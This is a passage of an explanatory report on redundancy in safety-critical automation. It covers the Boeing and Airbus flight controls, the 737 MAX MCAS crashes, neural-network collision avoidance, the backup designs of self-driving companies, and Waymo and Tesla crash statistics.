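Boeing's designers gave pilots more power to overrule such functions. Bartley explains that the 777's control wheel gets heavier as a pilot approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can still exceed it. On an Airbus, the normal control laws keep the aircraft within its limits whatever the pilot does with the sidestick. This prevents a frightened pilot from stalling the aircraft, but it also gives a protection more power over the aircraft when it acts on false data.

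### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes had a simpler technical cause. The aircraft keeps mechanical links between its main controls and actuators, but Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS, which turned the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, but MCAS ran on one computer at a time and relied on that computer's sensor.

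In October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, stopped when the pilots countered it with the electric trim switches, and started again a few seconds after they released the switches. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and another 157 people died.

Boeing had the components for redundancy but didn't use them. In its safety analysis, it had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", not catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within seconds. That assumption didn't account for the stall warning, conflicting airspeeds and repeated nose-down movements that the crews faced at the same time. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe has an effect only where analysts recognise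 that the result would be catastrophic.

Pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the electric stabiliser trim. On the flight immediately before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, did this and landed safely. Whether this fallback worked depended on who was in the cockpit and how quickly they understood what was happening.

The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and switches off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Two sensors can't show which of them is wrong, but they are enough here because the aircraft can fly without MCAS.

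### The A320 event of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, and at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus's preliminary assessment pointed to one of the elevator and aileron computers, the same type that overheated in the earlier A320 incident. In November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

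A bit flipped by radiation in one computer's memory is a typical random hardware fault, which a command-and-monitor pair is designed to catch. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. It required airlines to replace or modify the affected version of the computer before the next flight, apart from a few flights to reach a maintenance base. The directive covered about 6,000 aircraft. For most of them, technicians only had to reinstall an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. This remedy suggests that the newer software had made the aircraft vulnerable.

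If that diagnosis is right, the failed assumption was that the computer would detect or replace corrupted data before it moved the elevator. Thousands of aircraft had the design fault that let a random fault affect this one. The directive described a limited pitch-down and a brief loss of altitude, with the autopilot still engaged. This is consistent with the remaining protections having cut the disturbance short, though EASA also warned that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural strength.

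The event also shows the value of a uniform and well-documented fleet. Because Airbus knew which aircraft had which version, airlines could remove the suspected fault from most of them over a weekend. Maintenance can prevent a shared design fault from causing more failures, but only after the first one.

### How much of the safety record belongs to redundancy?

By 2006, Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours, and Traverse and colleagues concluded that experience had shown the system to be safe "with margins". The record is strong, but it provides limited statistical proof. Even if the flight controls had caused no catastrophe in 40 million hours, this would show with 95% confidence only that they cause fewer than one catastrophe in about 13 million hours. The target for a single catastrophic failure condition is 75 times stricter. Ricky Butler and George Finelli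 made a general version of this argument about software in the 1990s.

Another explanation for the record, besides redundancy, is that engineers can write down what flight computers must do. In the Airbus process, specialists in control and aircraft systems specify each function in a graphical language in which every symbol has a formal definition. A program then converts much of the specification into code. The tasks run in a fixed order at fixed intervals. Engineers can simulate the complete control system from the specification, test it on a rig with real actuators, and fly it on up to four test aircraft while they record more than 10,000 parameters.

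Certification rules require much of this effort, but Traverse and colleagues note that the rules don't clearly require a system to tolerate its own design faults. A manufacturer can rely on development assurance alone, or use fault tolerance to reduce the amount of assurance needed. Airbus uses both development assurance and fault tolerance, so its record can't show how well either would have worked alone.

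Maintenance restores lost redundancy before the rest runs out. The 777 may carry passengers for ten days with two of its nine lanes out, provided they are in different computers, but for only one day with a whole computer out. These limits keep the time between repairs short enough for triple redundancy to work as intended. Airbus prefers continuous monitoring to scheduled tests for the same reason, although Traverse and colleagues admit that monitors that report too much burden airlines.

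Pilots also contribute to this safety record, in ways that accident counts don't show. They recovered the 777 from its upset in 2005 and the A330 from two dives in 2008. When the Airbus computers lose their sensor data, they switch to simpler control laws without stall protection, and the crew must prevent stalls themselves. A driverless car has no trained professional in the driver's seat to take over.

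The record's main limitation is the lack of a comparison group. No airline operates a fleet in which one trained network replaces the flight computers, and no manufacturer has built half its aircraft with redundancy and half without. Even Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in too many ways for their accident rates to show whether four sets of software are better than one.

The individual events give better evidence than the overall record. In the two Airbus hardware incidents, the aircraft lost several identical computers at once and a different type of computer kept control, which is direct evidence that diverse hardware helps. In the 777 and A330 upsets, several healthy computers acted on bad data or a mistaken rule. An engineer applying these lessons to a car should therefore examine the sensors and the logic that selects which sensor data to use before adding another computer.

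### Neural networks for collision avoidance

Engineers have tested whether a neural network could meet aviation's standards on a small, well-defined job. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It takes the distance, direction, heading and speed of another aircraft and advises the drone to continue or to turn left or right, either gently or sharply. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance for a very large number of situations and stored it in a table.

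The ACAS Xu table took up about 2 gigabytes, a lot for avionics hardware. Kyle Julian and colleagues at Stanford University trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes. Each network has five inputs and 300 simple units across its hidden layers. These networks became the standard test case for neural-network verification, although the official ACAS Xu standard uses tables.

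Verification here means proving that a network behaves correctly for every input in a range, not just for a sample. For example, it can mean proving that the network never advises "continue" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, a method for checking such properties. Each hidden unit either passes on its input or outputs zero, so once we know which units are active, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can solve. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex solves the equations while leaving most of these choices open, and considers a unit's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to.

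The method proved many of the properties that Katz and colleagues tested. It ran out of time on others, and for some it found inputs for which the network violated the property. These inputs are useful because they give engineers specific errors to correct.

Proving properties of single decisions doesn't prove that a whole encounter ends safely. Each turn changes the geometry that forms the network's next input, and a series of individually reasonable turns can still lead to a collision. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed complete encounters by working backwards from collisions to the situations that could have led to them. They found that an early prototype of the networks was unsafe, even when the other aircraft flew straight. Open-loop and closed-loop tests of driving software differ in a similar way.

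One proposed solution, from a group including Airbus engineers in 2021, is a hybrid that keeps part of the original table. It uses the network only where the group can prove that the network's advice is acceptable, and falls back on the table everywhere else. The table gives the design a trusted answer for every input, which most learned systems lack.

ACAS Xu is also unusually easy to specify. Its networks take five numbers as input, and an engineer can use those numbers to define "directly ahead and approaching". A network that finds a runway in a camera image takes millions of numbers, and nobody can write down exactly which combinations of pixels show a runway. Similar proofs are therefore easier to produce for small learned controllers than for perception networks or end-to-end networks.

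### What the rules allow

When engineers can't verify a complex function directly, they can limit what it can do. The industry standard ASTM F3269 describes how to do this with run-time assurance, the aviation version of Simplex. The standard was first published in 2017 for drones and broadened to other aircraft in 2021. Engineers have to assure the safety monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level the hazard requires, but the complex function can be a neural network.

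Checkers still have weaknesses under the standard. A monitor that takes the aircraft's position from a learned vision system is only as trustworthy as that system. On Qantas Flight 72, the computers applied a proven recovery action at the wrong time because of false sensor data.

Rules for the learned function itself have developed more slowly. EASA classifies AI applications by how much authority they have. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems team up with a person, and level 3 systems act more independently. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for detailed rules on trustworthy AI in aviation, covering levels 1 and 2. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have jointly drafted a development process, ARP6983/ED-324, for aviation products that use machine learning. The draft focuses on models that engineers train before deployment and then freeze, so that the network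 used in flight is the same one that passed testing.

Levels of human involvement are different from levels of criticality. Aviation grades criticality by development assurance level (DAL), from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, through B for hazardous and C for major, down to E for functions with no effect on safety. In *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, Traverse (2026) considers which level cockpit AI might need and puts a question mark after each one.

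| Possible role | Examples | Conditions of use | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Radio messages, document search, choosing a path | Frequent; crew not under stress | C? |
| Virtual co-pilot | Detecting an incapacitated pilot; continued safe flight and landing | Rare; with limitations and perhaps a vote | B? |
| "Savior" | Inventing a solution in an emergency | Exceptional; a stressed crew activates it | B? |

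None of the three roles is at level A, where the flight computers belong. The suggestions come from one engineer rather than a regulator, but that engineer, Traverse, helped design the Airbus fly-by-wire system.

The last two roles are easier to justify because emergencies are rare. Suppose an aircraft needs a virtual co-pilot once in 100,000 flight hours, and the co-pilot fails in one of every 100 such emergencies. An emergency in which the co-pilot fails would then occur once in 10 million flight hours, which is the limit for a hazardous failure condition. A network that fails 1% of the time would be too unreliable to fly the aircraft continuously, but as a last resort it might save 99 of every 100 flights that would otherwise crash.

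The calculation covers only the times when the crew needs help. If the same network could also take control of a healthy aircraft by mistake, that error could happen at any other time and would need its own limit. MCAS and the stall protection on Qantas 72 both caused harm by responding to emergencies that didn't exist.

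## How do self-driving companies combine modules, end-to-end networks and backups?

Waymo, Mobileye, NVIDIA, Tesla and Wayve all use large neural networks for driving, and all describe some kind of backup, such as a spare computer, a checker or a second set of sensors. They disagree about which backups a car needs. Most public information about these designs comes from the companies' own blogs and talks, which promote products and give few engineering details.

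The need for backups depends on whether a person is watching the road. At Level 2 of the industry's automation scale, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the human takes over when asked. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within its permitted area and conditions, so it must handle its own failures.

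### Waymo's jointly trained model

Waymo runs driverless taxis at Level 4. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, describes a model with three large parts:

- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs a list of objects, along with embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that describe the scene in more detail.
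- A vision-language model (VLM), which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane may be clear, but the VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.
- A world decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path.

Training uses errors in the final output to adjust all three parts, so this is a jointly trained pipeline. The model also produces readable outputs, such as objects and the road layout, which Waymo uses to check planned paths, run simulations and score the driving. The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller network with the same structure to reproduce its behaviour.

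The encoder and the VLM give the car two chances to detect something odd, such as legs below a moving sheet of plywood. Both feed the same decoder, so they aren't separate channels. Waymo considers VLMs too slow for real-time control, so the VLM might help with a burning vehicle in the distance but not with a man who steps out from behind a van.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argues for fewer and larger models in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). The industry's early systems had separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and handling traffic lights, and he says such systems become impossible to maintain as they grow. But he also rejects a single network that turns pixels into steering commands, because engineers can't easily tell how it reaches a decision.

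In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Thirumalai said that purely end-to-end designs had fallen short of Waymo's safety standard for a service of its size. He gave no measurements to support this. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with years of testing behind it. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a monolithic design is easy to start with but "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. Understanding AI notes that Waymo's design lets engineers test parts with known functions separately. For example, if they know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether the encoder found them all.

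Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a computer with two independent systems that normally work together. If one develops a fault, the other takes over. This protects the car against hardware faults such as a broken chip. Both systems probably run the same trained model, in which case the design doesn't protect against the model's mistakes.

### How independent is a learned checker?

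Waymo guards against those mistakes with a validation layer, a separate onboard system that checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. It blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. In August 2026 the company added that this layer is itself "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. Waymo does not explain in either post what the car does after the layer blocks a path.

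Waymo calls the validation layer independent, which could mean that it is a separate program, was trained on different data, or perceives the road on its own. In its posts, Waymo claims only that it is a separate system. Waymo says in the December post that the model's readable outputs make it possible to validate paths while the car is driving, and that the decoder also produces "signals for trajectory validation". So the layer probably relies on at least some objects and predictions from the model it checks. Waymo may also give it raw lidar data, but doesn't mention this.

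Giving the checker its own obstacle detector could make a large difference. Suppose that 80% of the model's dangerous paths come from bad planning and 20% from objects it failed to detect. A checker that catches 99% of the planning mistakes but uses the model's list of objects would catch about 79% of all dangerous paths, making them roughly five times rarer. If the checker's own detector also caught 90% of the missed objects, dangerous paths would be about 36 times rarer than with no checker.

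Engineers can train a learned checker on paths that the planner got wrong. It may then catch the planner's known mistakes better than an unrelated checker would, but this training gives no assurance about mistakes that nobody has found. Waymo also cannot use Littlewood and Rushby's argument for multiplying probabilities, because it requires a second channel so simple that it may contain no faults.

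*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a research design whose main path combines AI perception models through a voter, while a fallback path perceives the surroundings with simpler, non-AI algorithms. Those algorithms are less likely to make the same mistakes as a neural network. They also recognise less, so a car that relied on them might brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

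Independence is also a problem when Waymo evaluates its software. The company uses an AI system called the Critic to find bad driving in recorded and simulated trips, and says that without it the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so they could share weaknesses. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they used language models as judges: the models accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

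### Mobileye's two views of the road

Waymo combines its sensor data early, inside one encoder, while Mobileye combines its data late. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. The production design puts both systems in one car, where each builds its own complete model of the surroundings. The camera system is the main one, and the radar and lidar system is an addition.

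Mobileye argues that many cars have complementary sensors rather than redundant ones. If cameras identify objects and lidar measures how far away they are, losing either means losing that information. Mobileye therefore requires each of its two channels to detect everything. But radar and lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so the cameras need some other backup for that, such as a signal sent by the traffic light itself.

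Late fusion can also waste information. Suppose an unclear shape at the kerb is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a post before the sensor data are considered. The camera and lidar provide independent evidence, and each sensor's data are three times as likely for a pedestrian as for a post. Each sensor alone gives a 75% chance of a pedestrian. Together they give odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1, or 90%. If the car reacts only above 80%, it misses the pedestrian unless it combines the evidence before deciding. Mobileye could reduce this problem by passing on each channel's probabilities instead of its final decisions.

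Waymo told Axios that its models' perception was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. This supports using several kinds of sensor, but it doesn't show whether to combine their data early or late. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, says that a car with separate channels can keep driving safely when one fails, while a car with early fusion has to stop immediately. Early fusion doesn't always have this weakness, since engineers can train a fused network to cope with missing sensors. Mobileye also claims that separate channels need far less test driving.

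Mobileye describes two channels that each model the car's surroundings, but not two planners, so a planning mistake could still affect the car when both models are right. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) adds a crowd-sourced map and the RSS safety rules as further protections. The company programs the rules directly because it sees no need for a network to learn them. When the channels disagree, the primary-guardian-fallback method can decide between them.

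*Compound AI* also explains that Mobileye splits driving into sensing, planning and acting so that engineers can develop each part independently and use a model suited to its task. Yet the company calls its design a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms. In an earlier essay, Mobileye argued that a pure end-to-end system might drive for a few hours between failures, far too little for a driverless car, and noted that a Tesla demonstration had managed about one hour. The Tesla figure is out of date, since the company now runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat.

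Mobileye has also added a slower reasoning layer to its design. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that Shashua announced the layer, which is designed to understand the context of a scene and sits above the software that plans the car's path in real time. Waymo similarly divides the work between a fast encoder and a slower VLM.

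Mobileye's driverless system is further from wide use than Waymo's. IoT World Today's *Mobileye Steps up Self-Driving Operations in Germany* describes a version with 13 cameras, six radars and nine lidars, which the company could test on German roads only with a safety driver. Mobileye planned to first deploy the system in the US in 2026, in Volkswagen's ID. Buzz, and later in Europe. In July 2026 it announced plans for its own robotaxi service, according to TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

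Mobileye (2026) reports that in March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended the company's safety management system for Level 4. A safety management system is a set of company processes, so the recommendation doesn't show how often both channels miss the same pedestrian.

### NVIDIA and Mercedes: two stacks

NVIDIA's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA has two parallel stacks, each a set of programs that runs from perception to planning. An end-to-end AI stack does the main driving. It runs Alpamayo, a model that takes in images and language and outputs driving actions. A "classical" safety stack, which NVIDIA describes as safety-certified, is meant to add redundancy and keep the car within set limits.

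The safety stack is less likely to catch the end-to-end network's perception errors if the two share cameras or training data. NVIDIA doesn't specify whether they do. Even a "classical" stack can have training data, because it can contain neural networks, for example to detect objects.

NVIDIA also doesn't explain how the car decides when the stacks disagree. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane. The end-to-end stack plans to cross a solid line to get past, and the safety stack rejects this because it breaks a traffic rule. If the safety stack always takes priority, the car stays behind the lorry, and the end-to-end stack is of little use in the unusual situations it is meant for. If the end-to-end stack can overrule the safety stack, the car might also follow a dangerous plan.

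A third possibility is for the safety stack to intervene only when a collision is close. The car could then pass the lorry, but the safety stack would have less distance to correct a real mistake. NVIDIA says the stack provides "safety guardrails", which could describe this arrangement or a stricter one.

The CLA's system is Level 2, so for now the human driver is the last resort. NVIDIA expected the system to launch in the US by the end of 2026, with Level 4 as a later goal. The car's five-star Euro NCAP safety rating doesn't show how well the two stacks work together. NVIDIA says the car's active safety features, which help avoid or soften collisions, contributed to that rating.

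### Tesla's case for one network

Tesla used to divide driving into modules too. According to Understanding AI, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference that modules made debugging much easier but that human values proved hard to write as code. The company then replaced its old software with an end-to-end design.

Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, gives the example of a large puddle. Driving into the oncoming lane is usually wrong, but it may be better than driving through the puddle if the road ahead is clearly empty. Driving involves many small trade-offs like this, and he thinks a network can learn them from human drivers more easily than programmers can write rules for them.

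Elluswamy's second argument is that the interface between modules can lose useful information. In one of his videos, the car waits for chickens that want to cross the road. In another, geese are resting on the road, and the car backs up and drives around them. A perception module that reported only "bird" would miss this difference, and programmers would struggle to define categories for a bird's intentions. He also argues that a single network takes a predictable time to respond, and that training on all the data together avoids fixes to one part of the system that break another.

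The difficulty is the amount of input. Tesla's own estimate, in a post that Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces, assumes seven cameras with 5 million pixels each, 36 frames per second and 30 seconds of history, divided into patches of 5 by 5 pixels. That makes

7 × 36 × 5,000,000 × 30 / 25 ≈ 1.5 billion patches,

which Tesla rounds up, with its other inputs, to about 2 billion. The network has to reduce these to two numbers, the next steering and acceleration commands. With so many inputs, it can easily learn a false connection, such as braking because tree branches are moving. Tesla tries to prevent this with unusual examples collected from its customers' cars.

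Mauricio Muñoz of the research centre AI Sweden thinks end-to-end systems are more prone to such shortcuts than modular ones, whose smaller parts are easier to inspect. Yoshida quotes him in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, along with Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University. Koopman says end-to-end systems are popular partly because companies need fewer people to label images and less code to connect modules, so they can get a system working quickly. He nevertheless calls the approach "dangerous for safety".

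Besides driving commands, Tesla's network can output detected vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and explanations in words. Elluswamy says engineers can use these to find out what the network misinterpreted when it takes a wrong action. But they come from the same network as the driving commands, and a correct description of a pedestrian doesn't prove that the network used that information to steer.

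Tesla's backup is mainly in the hardware. Each car has two main chips, with redundant power supplies, sensor inputs and communications. Both run copies of the neural networks and compare results, and either can drive the car if the other fails. When both are working, Tesla uses their combined power to run more capable software. A car with one failed chip may therefore drive less well, though Elluswamy doesn't discuss this. Comparing results can reveal a corrupted calculation, but not a mistake the network learned in training.

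In his talk, Elluswamy doesn't mention a separately built checker or a second type of sensor for detecting obstacles. Tesla says it has supplied the software to 1.3 million vehicles. Customers supervise it in their own cars, but by June 2026 the company was also running taxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas without human supervision, so nobody in those cars was ready to correct the network.

### Wayve's plans beyond supervised driving

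Wayve, a British company, also trains a single network for the whole driving task, but sells it to carmakers instead of building cars. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that building a separate network for each application would overload the company, so it needs one that adapts quickly to different customers. In an interview with Auto Express, Wayve's president, Erez Dagan, contrasts the single network with systems that first build a full description of the surroundings and then add a decision layer.

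The company's own diagram is more complicated. Understanding AI noticed that it includes a "safety expert sub-system", but could find no details of how this works. Wayve has also written about an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem, which it improves with simulated emergencies and could extend with other types of sensor. Its description of enriching the subsystem's "latent representations" (internal learned numbers) suggests a specialised part of the learned system rather than a separately built checker, but isn't clear enough to be sure.

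Carmakers can add protection of their own. Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* describes a package that combines Wayve's network with a Qualcomm chip and active safety systems, which typically include emergency braking. A car with this package would not depend on the network alone, but how much the safety systems help would depend on when they can override it.

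The Ford Mustang Mach-E that Driving Vision News (2026) tested in January had cameras all around and no lidar. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve's third-generation platform will introduce different sensors and a system design suitable for Levels 3 and 4, at which cars drive without constant supervision. *Wayve*, an unofficial compilation by kvynlim, lists plans for driverless taxi trials in London in 2026 and supervised consumer cars in 2027.

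### What still separates the designs

The table summarises what the companies have described. "Not described" doesn't mean that a car lacks the feature.

| | Waymo | Mobileye Drive | NVIDIA/Mercedes CLA | Tesla | Wayve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three parts, trained jointly | Separate parts, with some end-to-end learning | End-to-end stack and classical stack | One network with readable side outputs | One network |
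| Sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras, lidar, radar | Several types; details not described | Cameras | Cameras on the 2026 test car |
| Separate channels | Not described; two computing engines | Two, at least for modelling the surroundings | Two stacks | None described; two chips with copies | Not described |
| Checker | AI-based validation layer | RSS rules and guardian | Classical stack, probably | Chips compare results | "Safety expert sub-system"; role unclear |
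| Fallback | Second engine; action after a rejected path not described | Other channel | Human driver; role of classical stack unclear | Second chip; human driver in customers' cars | Human driver |
| Human supervision | No | No, once deployed; safety driver in German tests | Yes | Customers' cars yes, robotaxis no | Yes; driverless trials planned |

Waymo and Tesla both now pass training errors all the way from the driving decision back to the sensors, although people often describe Waymo as modular and Tesla as end-to-end. Both companies' systems also produce readable outputs and carry duplicate computing hardware. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's model would look very similar to Tesla's and Wayve's if Waymo removed the sensor fusion encoder. Other companies also mix modules with end-to-end training. Mathias Pillin, the chief technology officer of Bosch Mobility, said at a conference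 covered by Yoshida that his company keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning but can train them end to end.

The companies' other differences matter more for redundancy than how many networks they use. Waymo's car has lidar, which could detect the sheet of plywood as a solid object in the dark, and a validation layer that could reject a path through it. Tesla's robotaxi depends on its cameras and on two copies of its networks. Mobileye is the most modular of the five, and the only one that publicly claims to have two channels that use different sensors and can each drive the car alone.

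Most of these companies add protection when they remove the human driver. Mobileye sells the camera subsystem alone for SuperVision, which assists a human driver, and adds the radar and lidar channel for driverless cars. Wayve and NVIDIA treat Level 4 as a further stage, and Wayve plans a new sensor design for it. Tesla has removed the driver from some cars without announcing a second type of sensor or a separate checker. It therefore relies more than the others on making the main network good enough.

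Companies also change these designs while still collecting evidence about them. Before Waymo published its December 2025 account, Koopman told Yoshida that a Waymo robotaxi built on end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle". He considered it "really suspect" to claim that safety data from the earlier design would apply to the new one.

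## Do crash records show that one design is safer?

Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets. But crash records don't show whether Waymo's design is safer than Tesla's, because the two fleets differ in many ways besides design and Tesla has driven few miles without a human supervisor. The few crashes in which investigators found which part of the system failed are more useful for comparing architectures than crash totals.

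### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes the most detailed figures of any driverless service. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
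|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92% to 98% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals are based on the approximate number of crashes behind each rate, assuming the human benchmark is exact. The last row has the widest interval because it is based on about three Waymo crashes. The benchmark predicts about 58 crashes for that row.

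Waymo's own researchers built the benchmark and published their method in a peer-reviewed journal (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*). They start from police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo drives, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense areas have more crashes. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because an average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles and Waymo's figures include each Waymo that crashes.

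The injury benchmark includes a correction for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which the US government estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction, which probably makes Waymo look slightly worse on those measures.

The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it includes drunk drivers and old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that this kind of comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Sober, attentive drivers in new cars would be a harder standard to beat, but Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate their crash rate.

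The best independent check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

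This is a reduction of 68%, with an uncertainty range of about 60% to 76% that accounts only for chance. There were 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes overall, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

Waymo's remaining crashes depend partly on other drivers. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these make up almost half of its injury crashes. The figures include crashes that weren't Waymo's fault, and a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind, whatever its architecture.

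### What Tesla has published

Most of Tesla's data come from customers who supervise its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or a similar restraint.

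Tesla compares this rate with a US average and with its own cars driven manually. The first comparison is weak. Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the US average reflects cars more than 12 years old, and concludes that Tesla's headline claims don't stand up to scrutiny. Tesla acknowledges that its estimate depends on assumptions about unreported crashes and differences between data sets.

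Comparing Teslas using FSD with Teslas not using it keeps the make of car the same. EVwire reports that, for 2025, Tesla found 45% fewer major collisions with FSD on highways, 69% fewer on main roads and 40% fewer on local streets. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and may drive manually in snow or heavy traffic. Both this comparison and the one in Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety evidence for FSD, are between a person with the software and a person without it. Neither can show how often the network would have crashed without human supervision.

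Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. From these reports, Motorhead, a pseudonymous critic of Tesla, counts 950 airbag crashes with the company's driver assistance from January to September 2026 and argues that crashes rose faster than mileage (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). The count doesn't separate FSD from Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. The federal rules also include any crash where the system was on in the 30 seconds before it, while Tesla uses five seconds.

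Tesla now also publishes mileage for its taxis. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*, the taxis covered 3.1 million miles without a human supervisor between 22 January and 18 October 2026, about two-thirds of them in Austin. Tesla reports no injuries and no airbag deployments. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 airbag deployments over the same distance.

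Earlier estimates were much worse. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the news site Electrek put the taxis at one crash per 57,000 miles, which is nearly four times as often as human drivers crash by Tesla's own figure. Electrek used 14 crashes over roughly 800,000 miles, and it had to estimate the mileage. Even if the mileage is right, a count that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. A safety monitor was in the car for nearly all of those miles. In one of the crashes, a taxi backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph, which few human drivers would report. Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information, according to another Fortune article (2026).

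By November, NHTSA had 43 crash reports on Tesla's taxis, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway. Eight involved the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built two-seat taxi. Four of those happened in the taxi service at 5 mph or less, without injuries. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers, one of which hit another vehicle at 53 mph. Tesla's 3.1 million miles exclude these test cars and any taxi with a safety monitor, so dividing the 43 reports by that mileage would give a meaningless rate.

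### What zero crashes in 3.1 million miles can show

If a fleet has λ injury crashes per million miles on average, the chance that it has none in n million miles is e^(−λn). A rate of about 3/n would produce no injury crashes 5% of the time. For Tesla's 3.11 million miles, the 95% upper confidence limit is therefore 0.96 injury crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Number expected at the human rate | Chance of having none at the human rate |
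|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 9.1 | about 1 in 9,000 |
| Airbag deployed | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.5 | 59% |

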